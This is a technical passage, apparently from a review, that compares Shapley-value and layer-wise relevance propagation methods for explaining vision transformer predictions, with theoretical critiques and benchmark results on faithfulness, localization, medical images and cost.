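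If a missing feature is equally likely to be on or off, the expected output is 0.75 with neither feature known, 1 with only the first, 0.5 with only the second, and 1 with both. The Shapley values are therefore 0.375 for the first feature and −0.125 for the second, so the "irrelevant" second feature gets a third as much credit as the first, with the opposite sign.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) goes too far in concluding that the whole approach is fundamentally flawed because it includes coalitions that should not count in an explanation. The score of −0.125 correctly reflects that learning the second feature first lowers the expected output from 0.75 to 0.5. It is a wrong answer only for someone who wants to know which features guarantee the prediction, and a direct search for a minimal set of features would answer that question better. The proofs establish that such functions exist,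 but not that they are common among trained image classifiers. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* leaves their distribution to future research.

### What an attribution reveals about nearby images

Bilodeau and colleagues ask whether attributions can predict how a model responds to small changes in its input. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- Completeness means that the attributions add up to the model's output minus its average output on a set of baseline inputs.
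- Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP with marginal removal and integrated gradients have both. Suppose a user looks at such an attribution to decide whether brightening a pixel would raise the output or lower it. Let the specificity and the sensitivity be the probabilities of a correct verdict in the two cases, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

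$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves equality, so no way of reading the attribution can guarantee more than guessing does.

The proof relies on the baseline. Suppose a model has a single input, the brightness of a pixel, which is 1 in the actual image and 0 in the baseline. By completeness, the attribution is $f(1) - f(0)$. If both outputs are 0.5, the attribution is zero, whether $f$ is rising, falling or flat around 1. In general, one can give the attribution any desired value by changing the model's behaviour far from the image while keeping it fixed nearby. The theorem only requires the class of possible models to be rich enough to contain these altered versions, which is true of ordinary neural networks. It also extends to groups of features such as patches.

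Bilodeau and colleagues describe a real case of this mistake, in which researchers studying clinical trials concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's outcome. That conclusion does not follow from the values. CP-LRP's score of zero for patch B would mislead in the same way, since removing B raises the output by two thirds.

The theorem covers fewer methods than its title suggests. It excludes plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input) and LIME. Gradients provably succeed if the changes are small enough. The theorem as proved also excludes conditional removal, and therefore Shapley values from a surrogate, although Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional removal.

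LRP does not fit the assumptions either, because its scores are supposed to add up to the output itself, not to a difference from a baseline. Under some of its rules, the scores also depend on how a network computes its function, so two networks with identical outputs can get different explanations. These mismatches are not evidence that LRP predicts the effect of small changes any better.

Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, because the theorem is about the worst case and attributions may be more reliable on trained models. For a simple family of models, $ax^n - x$ with a random $a$, the attribution has the wrong sign in more than a quarter of cases. In experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten networks for each, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing almost everywhere. The simpler methods sometimes did much better on tables, but on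 images they too were no better than guessing.

The image experiments provide little evidence about patches in a vision transformer. The networks were convolutional, and the test changed one pixel at a time by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP, however, had estimated its scores by hiding whole groups of pixels, and there is no particular reason to expect those scores to predict the effect of slightly brightening one pixel within a group.

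As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the task and querying the model directly. Suppose ten pixels hold a watermark and the model's output cannot change faster than its input. About 20,000 runs are then enough to detect whether a 5% change in those pixels moves the output by more than 1%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. That is fewer runs than KernelSHAP needs to converge on one image, and they directly test what the user wanted to know.

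### Correlated patches and retrained models

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns comparisons between models. When features are strongly correlated, as neighbouring patches are, training can produce equally good models that rely on different features. Suppose one model relies more on the left half of a dog's face and another on the right half. A faithful ranking puts a different half first for each model, so it can't also be stable across the two. The only way to avoid this conflict is to leave the order of the two halves unspecified. The proof is a short argument by contradiction, and the paper includes a computer-checked version in the Lean language.

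A heatmap describes the classifier that produced it, so another training run on the same photographs may lead to a different heatmap. This limits SHAP and LRP equally, but it does not make an explanation of one fixed classifier wrong.

### Additive scores for a model that is not additive

Both SHAP and LRP summarise a prediction as a sum of scores. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves that a transformer with a single layer can't work like such a sum. No choice of weights makes its output equal to

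$$b + \sum_i w_i(t_i)$$

for every sequence of tokens $t_i$ up to a maximum length of two or more, unless all the scores $w_i$ after the first position are zero.

The reason is easiest to see without position embeddings. If every token in a sequence is the same, attention averages identical values, so the result is the same however many tokens there are. An additive model would instead add another score for each extra token. Similarly, when attention masking removes patches from an image of a uniform blue sky, the average over the remaining patch tokens doesn't change.

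In the example attention head, the Shapley values under attention masking predict an output of 2.67 for patch A alone and −0.67 for patch B alone. The real outputs are 3.33 and 0, each 0.67 higher. The predictions are wrong because the interaction between the patches lowers their joint output by 1.33, and the Shapley values split that reduction equally between A and B.

This result is a serious problem for anyone who uses the scores to predict what the model would do with other patches missing. It doesn't refute Shapley values, which average over interactions by design and don't require the model to be additive. But it explains why removing two patches with modest scores can have a large effect, and why a heatmap alone can't reveal this. LRP scores have the same limitation and even less basis for such predictions, because they divide up a single output and don't measure what happens for other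 coalitions of patches.

### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

If Shapley values could be obtained from attention with little computation, nobody would need 100,000 model runs. Attention flow, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed together with attention rollout, treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes between tokens in successive layers. A token's score is the largest flow that can pass between it and the output. In *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021) prove that these flows are Shapley values, at least layer by layer. They also prove that raw attention weights and the effects of removing single tokens are not Shapley values, apart from degenerate cases.

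The catch lies in the game. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) defines the value of a coalition as the sum of its members' separate flows:

$$v(S) = \sum_{i \in S} F_i$$

Player $i$ then adds exactly $F_i$ to any coalition it joins, so its Shapley value is also $F_i$. The paper calls this correspondence trivial. The same construction would turn any list of numbers, including a random heatmap, into Shapley values. A proof that attention weights can't be Shapley values must therefore restrict which games are allowed.

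*Attention Flows for General Transformers* also suggests that the earlier construction may violate the symmetry axiom, because two equivalent tokens can receive unequal payoffs. Suppose two tokens could each send a flow of 0.4, but both must use one pipe with a capacity of 0.5. A joint flow of 0.5 could be split into 0.4 and 0.1, or into 0.25 each, and an algorithm that only maximises the total may return either split. Calculating each token's flow separately restores symmetry, but the two flows then add up to 0.8, more than the pipe can carry.

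Covert and colleagues answer this claim in their paper on ViT Shapley, noting that attention flow is easy to compute because it treats each feature's influence as strictly additive, but that it therefore leaves out interactions. The worked head supports their point. With one layer, the flow to each patch is simply its attention weight, so A and B both score 0.4. These scores satisfy Shapley's axioms for the flow game, but they don't account for the values 5 and 0, and thus leave out most of what determines the output. SHAP's game uses the model's prediction, which is why it requires more computation.

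### Conservation allows too many answers

LRP has a harder time than SHAP here, because even a fully specified model and image leave the explanation open. Consider a small network with two positive inputs:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,x_2), \qquad f = h_1 - h_2$$

The second input cancels, so the output always equals $x_1$. For inputs of 1 and 3, the hidden neurons are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. LRP divides this output as follows:

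| Rule | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, ε close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.05 | 0.875 | 0.125 | 1 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 1 |
| z+-rule | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

Every row conserves relevance, but the z+-rule gives three quarters of it to the second input, which never changes the output. This violates Shapley's axioms. A network that computed $x_1$ directly would get scores of 1 and 0 under every rule. The z+-rule fails because it drops the negative contribution of $h_2$, which would have cancelled the second input's share. The γ-rule partly does the same.

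Heatmaps for vision transformers are noisy under the ε-rule. Choosing γ means trading one kind of error for another, and conservation does not help determine which value to use.

### Can deep Taylor decomposition choose the rule?

Deep Taylor decomposition was meant to supply the missing principle. Sixt and Landgraf analyse it for networks with rectifier activations and find that it does so in neither of two cases. If the root points stay fixed when a layer's input changes slightly, the recursive procedure reduces to a form of Gradient × Input:

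$$R(x) = R(\tilde x) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde x)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the root point. If the root points move with the input, their own derivatives enter the formula. Nothing in the theory restricts these derivatives, so one can choose root points that justify practically any explanation.

They also tested whether the usual rules satisfy the theory's assumptions. A rectifier network is linear within small regions of its input space, so a first-order expansion is exact only if the root point lies in the same region as the input. In a random three-layer network, every rule they tried placed some root points in a different region. For some of these points, the network produced the same output as for the input, so comparing the two could not explain that output.

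The LRP rules for transformers also leave the choice of root point open. Achtibat and colleagues chose theirs for LayerNorm because expanding around the actual input would lose nearly all the relevance. That is a sensible reason, but it means they judged the root point by the explanation it produces. In their derivation, they also treat a neuron's relevance as its activation times a constant, an assumption that Sixt and Landgraf accept at most locally.

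Sixt and Landgraf connect these gaps to a practical failure shown earlier by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, in which the z+-rule can produce almost the same heatmap for every class. The rule passes on only positive shares of relevance, and repeated mixing with positive shares evens out differences. Suppose every layer has two neurons, and each passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 40% to the other. If the explanations of two classes start with all their relevance on different neurons, the difference between them shrinks to a fifth with each layer. After 12 layers, each neuron's share of the relevance differs between the two explanations by only about four billionths of the total.

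A 2022 benchmark by Arras, Osman and Samek seemed to contradict this, because the z+-rule highlighted the right objects well when a model answered questions about synthetic images of simple objects. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar model and compared 1,000 heatmaps. Changing the question changed the heatmap, but explaining a wrong answer instead of the right one made almost no visible difference. They suggest that the model combines the question with the image features before its last layers, so the heatmap can reflect the question without reflecting the answer. Retraining those last layers to answer "sphere" instead of "cube" would leave the heatmap the same.

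The criticism of the theory matters more for current vision transformer methods than this practical failure does. The recommended rules keep negative shares, which can keep the explanations of different classes distinct. If each neuron in the two-neuron example passed on shares of 1.5 and −0.5, the gap between the two classes would double with every layer instead of shrinking, though noise would grow in the same way. Sixt and Landgraf themselves report that combining the z+-rule in convolutional layers with the ε-rule in fully connected ones makes heatmaps depend on the class again, although most of the later convolutional layers still don't affect the details. Support for a particular set of LRP rules therefore has to come from tests.

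### How closely LRP tracks Shapley values

One such test compares LRP with sampled Shapley values on real models. Nishankar and colleagues divided 50 images into superpixels, estimated each superpixel's Shapley value from 64 random orderings, and calculated the rank correlation with the scores of several methods:

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
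| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Plain gradients | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The 95% intervals are about ±0.06, so HiLRP and Grad-CAM are too close to separate on Swin-T and PVT-v2, but HiLRP is clearly ahead on EfficientViT-B2.

A rank correlation of 0.53 means the two methods tend to favour the same regions but often order them differently. For rough comparison, ViT Shapley's trained explainer reached a correlation of nearly 0.8 with converged KernelSHAP values, though on a different model and with patches as players. Some of the shortfall here must come from sampling noise in the reference, which used 64 orderings. If two independent sampling runs correlated at 0.7, even the exact Shapley values would correlate with either run at only about 0.84.

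Theoretical guarantees do not predict the ranking of the methods. On Swin-T and PVT-v2, Grad-CAM agrees with the Shapley values much more than integrated gradients do, even though integrated gradients satisfy completeness and linearity and Grad-CAM satisfies neither. Conservation doesn't explain HiLRP's results either. HiLRP's pixel scores on a PVT-v2 model add up to only 0.38 of the logit, but they agree with the Shapley values as closely as its scores on Swin-T do.

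By default, HiLRP gives a patch like B no relevance within a head, as CP-LRP does. Some of HiLRP's disagreement with the Shapley values may come from such patches. Testing this would require adding AttnLRP to the comparison, preferably on a plain vision transformer with attention masking, where both methods can work on the same patches.

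## Accuracy and cost on real images

Two papers compare Shapley values with relevance propagation on photographs. Covert and colleagues found that their trained explainer, ViT Shapley, beat "LRP", while Achtibat and colleagues found that their own method, AttnLRP, beat KernelSHAP. Both results can be right because the papers tested different versions of both methods.

### Two comparisons with opposite winners

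Covert and colleagues measured insertion and deletion scores for ViT-Base on 1,000 ImageNette photographs and on MURA X-rays that the classifier had labelled abnormal. The method they call "LRP" is Transformer Attribution, which uses relevance only to weight attention maps. RISE, another method they compared, scores each patch by the average prediction over random masks that leave it visible.

| Method | Photographs, insertion (higher is better) | Photographs, deletion (lower is better) | X-rays, insertion | X-rays, deletion |
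|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.985 | 0.691 | 0.971 | 0.307 |
| Transformer Attribution ("LRP") | 0.967 | 0.779 | 0.900 | 0.551 |
| RISE | 0.977 | 0.860 | 0.957 | 0.573 |
| Attention in the last block | 0.962 | 0.793 | 0.890 | 0.592 |
| Removing one patch at a time | 0.969 | 0.917 | 0.926 | 0.694 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.967 | 0.930 | 0.897 | 0.796 |
| Attention rollout | 0.938 | 0.880 | 0.845 | 0.692 |
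| SmoothGrad | 0.947 | 0.942 | 0.870 | 0.813 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.914 | 0.937 | 0.899 | 0.681 |
| Random order | 0.951 | 0.951 | 0.849 | 0.847 |

A random patch order gets an insertion score of 0.951 on the photographs, probably because the classifier only has to distinguish ten classes and a few patches are enough for that. This leaves little room for improvement, so the deletion scores are more informative. Compared with a random order, ViT Shapley lowers the deletion score by 0.260 and Transformer Attribution lowers it by 0.172.

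Achtibat and colleagues used 3,200 ImageNet photographs and measured the area between perturbation curves, in logits. When they removed pixels in AttnLRP's order, the logit of ViT-Base averaged 7.67 with the least relevant pixels going first and 1.48 with the most relevant going first. The difference, 6.19, is AttnLRP's score:

| Method | ViT-Base, 16-pixel patches | ViT-Large, 16-pixel patches | ViT-Large, 32-pixel patches |
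|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, tuned γ | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |
| CP-LRP, tuned γ | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| GenAtt | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.19 | 2.21 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

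KernelSHAP beats CP-LRP with the ε-rule on two of the three models but loses to tuned CP-LRP on all three. Relevance propagation's advantage over Shapley values in this test therefore depends largely on the γ-rule.

### How the settings help each method

| | Test of ViT Shapley | Test of AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley method | Trained explainer, 196 patches | KernelSHAP, 100 superpixels, 2,000 samples |
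| LRP method | Transformer Attribution | CP-LRP and AttnLRP |
| Model that processes the damaged images | Fine-tuned surrogate | Original classifier |
| Removal | Attention masking | Pixels set to zero |
| Unit of removal | Patch | Pixel |
| Output | Probability | Logit |

The test gives ViT Shapley an advantage because it measures how the surrogate responds to masked patches, which is what ViT Shapley's explainer learns to predict. The other methods lacked this advantage. RISE and single-patch removal, for example, computed their scores by setting pixels to zero.

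Covert and colleagues ran two checks that weaken this objection. They repeated a deletion test with a model trained from the start on partial images, independently of the surrogate, and ViT Shapley still caused the fastest loss of accuracy. They also repeated the comparison on a classifier that needed no surrogate because it was trained with random masking, and got similar results. Both checks used models trained on partial images, so they do not show how ViT Shapley would score on an ordinary classifier when pixels are blanked out.

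The test of AttnLRP has the opposite bias. AttnLRP scores every pixel separately, while KernelSHAP gives one score to a whole superpixel of about 500 pixels. If the test removes single pixels, AttnLRP can damage many patches at once by spreading the zeroed pixels thinly across them, which superpixels do not allow. Achtibat and colleagues also chose γ with the same kind of test. They list SmoothGrad, attention rollout, GenAtt and one other rival as tuned, but not KernelSHAP.

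The curves run from the intact photograph to a blank one, so much of the score comes from images unlike any that the classifier saw in training. Achtibat and colleagues use the difference between two removal orders partly to reduce this effect, since any damage common to both orders cancels. But the damage can differ, because some rankings remove compact regions and leave recognisable pieces of the photograph, while others remove scattered pixels and cover it in speckle.

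Neither paper compares a trained explainer with AttnLRP. We also can't use their results to compare the two indirectly, because the papers share no Shapley method or LRP method. A fair comparison would add up AttnLRP's scores within each patch and remove whole patches, once with attention masking and once with blank pixels. It would also run AttnLRP on the surrogate, which is an ordinary vision transformer, so that both methods explain the same network.

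The rival methods tested in both papers give a partial check. SmoothGrad is close to random in both, and so is Grad-CAM on photographs, except on one ViT-Large model. But in the tests of DAP, a rollout method guided by Grad-CAM, plain Grad-CAM beat Transformer Attribution on three of four models. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM is implemented in different ways on transformers. Covert and colleagues applied it to the normalized input of the last attention layer, while Achtibat and colleagues used it to weight the last attention map.

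### Explaining classes the model did not choose

A user may want to know what speaks for "wolf" in a photograph that the model labels "dog". Covert and colleagues tested this by explaining the nine wrong classes of each ImageNette photograph. The table also gives the faithfulness correlation for the true class, for comparison:

| Method | Insertion, wrong classes | Deletion, wrong classes | Faithfulness, wrong classes | Faithfulness, true class |
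|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Shapley | 0.093 | 0.001 | 0.672 | 0.711 |
| RISE | 0.023 | 0.002 | −0.681 | 0.704 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.021 | 0.005 | −0.672 | 0.680 |
| Removing one patch at a time | 0.013 | 0.003 | −0.017 | 0.140 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.008 | 0.004 | 0.294 | 0.403 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.004 | 0.022 | −0.680 | 0.705 |
| Random order | 0.005 | 0.005 | – | – |

Transformer Attribution did worse than a random order at explaining wrong classes. Deleting the patches it ranked highest for a wrong class raised the probability of that class, presumably because the map still marked the object that the classifier had recognised. ViT Shapley was clearly the best at explaining wrong classes, and it was also the best at explaining the class "abnormal" on X-rays that the classifier labelled normal.

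For methods whose scores are never negative, such as RISE and Transformer Attribution, the correlation in the faithfulness column mainly reflects how many patches are missing. These methods all get about 0.70 for the true class and −0.68 for the wrong ones. The test removes random subsets of patches of every size. As it removes more patches, the sum of their scores grows, while the true class tends to become less probable and the other classes more probable. A map with the same positive score everywhere should therefore also get about 0.70 for the true class.

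A related test, sensitivity-n, avoids this by comparing only subsets of equal size. ViT Shapley did best on it overall, though not at every size, and its lead over Transformer Attribution was larger for the wrong classes.

AttnLRP has no matching result because Achtibat and colleagues computed relevance only for the predicted output. AttnLRP keeps negative relevance, which should help it separate classes, but its score of 6.19 is not evidence that it does.

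### Does the heatmap fall on the object?

Two benchmarks from 2026 rely mostly on localization. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) applied 13 methods to eight models, from ResNet-50 to hierarchical transformers. The methods explained each model's predicted class on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. The methods include GradientSHAP, LIME and AttnLRP, but not KernelSHAP or a trained explainer. AttnLRP ran only on ViT-Base, because its software has no rules for the attention in the other models.

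The table shows results for ViT-Base. "Peak in box" is the Pointing Game with a rectangle drawn around the object. "Energy on object" is the fraction of the heatmap's total that falls within the object's outline. The benchmark computed this measure for only some methods. "Instability" is how much the heatmap changes when the image changes slightly.

| Method | Peak in box | Energy on object | Instability (lower is better) |
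|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| LIME | 0.87 | – | 1.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | – | 0.93 |
| RISE | 0.73 | – | 0.19 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.70 | – | 1.42 |
| Attention rollout | 0.64 | – | 0.09 |
| Random baseline | 0.61 | 0.18 | – |

Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, which barely beat chance in the two removal tests, score near the top here because the tests measure different things. A heatmap with a blurred spot in the middle of the object passes the Pointing Game even if it ranks the patches within the object badly. A random point scores 0.61 because the boxes cover more than half of the average image. By the stricter measure, only 56% of the Grad-CAM heatmap's energy lies on the object. On Swin-B, its peak fell in the box every time, but only 51% of its energy lay on the object.

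Stability scores can also be misleading. Attention rollout is the most stable method on ViT-Base because its maps are nearly flat, and a blank map would be perfectly stable. Grad-CAM's score also depends on the implementation. Its instability fell from 1.94 to 0.27 when Nishankar and colleagues repeated the test on 100 images with their own code.

Method rankings were only weakly consistent between models. The rank correlation between two models' localization results averaged 0.35 and was only 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2. A method's success on a convolutional network is therefore weak evidence of how well it will work on a transformer.

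The other benchmark comes from the HiLRP paper, where Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with 14 other methods on ten architectures, two of them convolutional. The Pointing Game scores for the eight transformers include:

| Model | HiLRP | AttnLRP | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | LIME | GradientSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| DeiT-B | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.62 |
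| Swin-B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Mean | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.70 |

(On the last six models, AttnLRP is the extension that falls back on ordinary gradients wherever it has no rule.)

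HiLRP has the highest mean, but its scores range from 0.70 to 0.98 across architectures, while LIME's stay between 0.80 and 0.90. This doesn't fit the HiLRP paper's claim that HiLRP's scores vary least. HiLRP's advantage is clearest on the two EfficientViT models, where Grad-CAM fails. The HiLRP paper attributes this failure to a missing spatial feature map. The August benchmark, which shares several authors with that paper, found that EfficientViT does have such a map, with the usual 7 by 7 grid, but its activations are spread more evenly across the image than Swin's.

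The two benchmarks should not count as independent confirmation of each other. On ViT-Base, 11 of the 13 methods in the August benchmark have the same scores, to two decimals, as in the HiLRP paper. AttnLRP is one of the exceptions, scoring 0.83 in one and 0.78 in the other, and it scored 0.48 in the Pointing Game that accompanied GradSkip. Such a wide range for one method on one type of model suggests that the implementation, the images and the scoring can matter more than the choice of method.

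As a control for the localization scores, Nishankar and colleagues scored a fixed blob in the centre of the image, which ignores both the photograph and the model. It reached the maximum score on the Pointing Game and beat every real method on average precision and on overlap with the object. The objects in ImageNet-S are large and central, so a method can score well on these measures by favouring the centre. Photographs with small or off-centre objects would be a harder test, but they would still test agreement with the object's outline rather than faithfulness.

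### A correlation lost in noise

Both benchmarks also measured faithfulness correlation with the Quantus software toolkit, but the results were almost uninformative. In the HiLRP paper, the average correlation lay between −0.072 and 0.085 for all 118 combinations of model and method, while the scores of single images typically varied by 0.23. Nishankar and colleagues conclude that the measure can't separate good explanations from bad ones on modern transformers, because masking barely changes these models' outputs.

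The settings in the August benchmark suggest a simpler explanation. Each trial removed only 224 of 50,176 pixels (less than half a percent of the image), which would have little effect on even a fragile model. Correlations for ResNet-50, which handles missing patches poorly, were also close to zero for every method. Each image's correlation came from only 20 trials. If two quantities are unrelated, correlations computed from 20 pairs have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{19} = 0.23$, which is the spread the benchmarks found.

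The August benchmark also took the absolute value of every score before computing its metrics, which is a problem for signed methods. A pixel that AttnLRP marked as strong evidence against the class counted as strong evidence for it. This weakens the correlation between the scores and the drop in the output, and can move the peak in the Pointing Game.

Comparing the averages with the spread of single images also overstates the noise. An average over 100 images has a standard error of about 0.023, so the highest value, 0.085, is hard to attribute to chance. The significance test in the August benchmark is a better argument, since it found no consistent ranking of the methods across models (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues limit this conclusion to the settings they used. Covert and colleagues got correlations of about 0.7 when they removed up to all 196 patches and ran 1,000 trials per image,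 although those correlations had the opposite defect, in that any positive map scored well.

### Tests with a known answer

Retraining a classifier on images with parts removed makes such images familiar to it, but also lets it use the shape of the missing regions to predict the class. Because of this leak, ViT Shapley ranked below several other methods until Covert and colleagues removed the position embeddings.

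Artificial images avoid this because their makers know which parts matter. The August benchmark's survey of earlier work lists one such dataset that covers plain vision transformers, FunnyBirds. Researchers have used it to test gradient, Grad-CAM-type and perturbation methods, but not methods designed for attention, such as AttnLRP. Covert and colleagues deliberately left out such tests, arguing that they compare an explanation with what a model should rely on instead of what it does rely on. This objection is weaker if the makers also check that the model responds to the parts that are meant to matter.

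Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on text by asking language models questions about a passage and checking whether the token with the highest attribution score lay in the correct answer. On Flan-T5-XL, which like a vision transformer has only standard attention and feed-forward layers, AttnLRP succeeded in 94% of cases and CP-LRP in 91%. On Mixtral 8x7b, the figures were 96% and 50%. Using AttnLRP's rules in the attention layers alone raised CP-LRP's result only to 70%. The rest of the gain came from gated and routing layers, which a standard vision transformer lacks. This fits the small difference between the two methods on ImageNet.

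Parameter randomization is a more basic check of whether replacing the model's learned weights with random ones changes the heatmap. If it doesn't, the heatmap reflects the image or the architecture instead of what the model has learned. Nishankar and colleagues report that HiLRP passed this test. A method that passes can still credit the wrong patches, because the test only shows that the heatmap depends on the weights.

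### Medical images

Results on medical images depend heavily on how the Shapley values were estimated. On MURA's bone X-rays, ViT Shapley had its largest lead, with a deletion score of 0.307 against 0.537 for plain gradients, the best of the rivals. But Zhang and colleagues, who developed the self-explaining classifier SAP-ViT, found SHAP to be the weakest of four methods that they applied to the same ordinary vision transformer. The table shows insertion minus deletion, where higher is better:

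| Dataset | SHAP | LIME | Grad-CAM | Attention rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours (MRI) | 0.089 | 0.138 | 0.117 | 0.183 |
| COVID chest X-rays | 0.068 | 0.121 | 0.055 | 0.143 |
| Pneumonia chest X-rays | 0.076 | 0.248 | 0.187 | 0.136 |
| Breast ultrasound | −0.013 | 0.066 | 0.163 | 0.067 |
| Mean | 0.055 | 0.143 | 0.131 | 0.132 |

On breast ultrasound, SHAP's ranking was no better than chance. This may differ from the MURA result because the methods handle missing regions differently. Zhang and colleagues explained a standard classifier, and their SHAP heatmaps consist of scattered superpixels, whereas ViT Shapley uses patches and a surrogate trained on partial images. Too few samples could also explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues did not test any form of LRP, so their study does not show how SHAP and LRP compare on medical images.

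Neither result is clinical validation. Zhang and colleagues point out that insertion and deletion measure agreement with the model, not whether a highlighted region is medically relevant. If a classifier relies on a scanner artifact, a faithful explanation would highlight the artifact. That is useful to a developer but could mislead a doctor who takes the artifact for a lesion.

### Time and memory

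The methods differ in cost by a factor of more than 100,000. The times below come from different computers and show only the rough scale:

| Method | Work per image | Preparation | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, run to convergence | 300,000 to 1.2 million forward passes | Surrogate | 30 minutes to 2 hours |
| KernelSHAP, as accurate as ViT Shapley | About 120,000 forward passes | Surrogate | About 12 minutes |
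| KernelSHAP, 100 superpixels | 2,000 forward passes | None | About 2 seconds at 1,000 passes per second |
| ViT Shapley | One forward pass for all classes | Surrogate, then 19 to 60 hours for the explainer | 10 milliseconds |
| AttnLRP | One forward and one backward pass per class | Choice of γ | 57 milliseconds |

In the August benchmark, AttnLRP took 57 milliseconds on ViT-Base. Averaged over all eight models, GradientSHAP took 33 milliseconds, RISE 0.67 seconds, LIME 1.5 seconds and sliding a blank square across the image 11 seconds. Small differences between these times mean little, since SmoothGrad, which averages several gradients, took 21 milliseconds while a single plain gradient took 32. GradientSHAP's time suggests that it used far fewer samples than the default 200 in SHAP's GradientExplainer, which may have hurt its localization scores.

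ViT Shapley is faster per image than AttnLRP, but the time saved rarely makes up for the time spent training its explainer. If it saves 47 milliseconds per image, it must explain about 1.4 million images to make up for 19 hours of training. Explaining all ten ImageNette classes lowers that number to roughly 120,000, because AttnLRP needs a backward pass for each class. Speed alone is therefore a reason to train an explainer only for very large collections or many classes. The better reason is wanting Shapley values, which AttnLRP doesn't estimate.

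The Shapley methods use less memory at explanation time. Sampling needs only forward passes, which can discard each layer's activations as soon as the next layer has used them. LRP has to keep them for the backward pass. Gradient checkpointing reduces this memory by storing only some of the activations and recomputing the rest. According to Achtibat and colleagues, LRP then takes two forward passes and one backward pass, and its memory use grows with the square root of the number of layers. Even so, explaining a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 4,096 tokens of text took more memory than four 40-gigabyte graphics cards had, while perturbation methods could still run.

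An ordinary-sized vision transformer is far from this limit. ViT-Base has 144 attention heads, each with a 197 by 197 matrix of weights. Together, these matrices take about 22 megabytes in standard precision. For a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image with the same patch size, they would take 9.7 gigabytes if the program kept them all. Fast attention routines avoid storing the matrices, but Achtibat and colleagues could not use these routines in their measurements because LRP needs the attention weights.

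### Software

Achtibat and colleagues published their rules as a PyTorch library called LXT (LRP eXplains Transformers). HiLRP builds on LXT and adds rules for hierarchical models. The LRP in Captum, a more general explanation library, does not run on any of the transformers in the August benchmark because each contains layers it does not support. This is inconvenient but safer than silently falling back on ordinary gradients.

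The SHAP library runs on any classifier, but the user has to decide how to remove patches and how many coalitions to sample. Its default of 2,440 coalitions for 196 patches is far too few for KernelSHAP to converge. Covert and colleagues have published separate code for ViT Shapley.

Quantus provides many evaluation measures through one interface, so researchers can compute them the same way, but its defaults still need checking. The 224-pixel subsets that made faithfulness correlation uninformative are a Quantus default, though the reduction from 100 trials to 20 came from the August benchmark. Preprocessing also needs checking. Nishankar and colleagues found that scaling images with the usual ImageNet statistics badly damaged the accuracy of a model trained on pixel values between 0 and 1. A heatmap made with the wrong scaling explains a malfunctioning classifier, even if every rule in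 the explanation software is correct.
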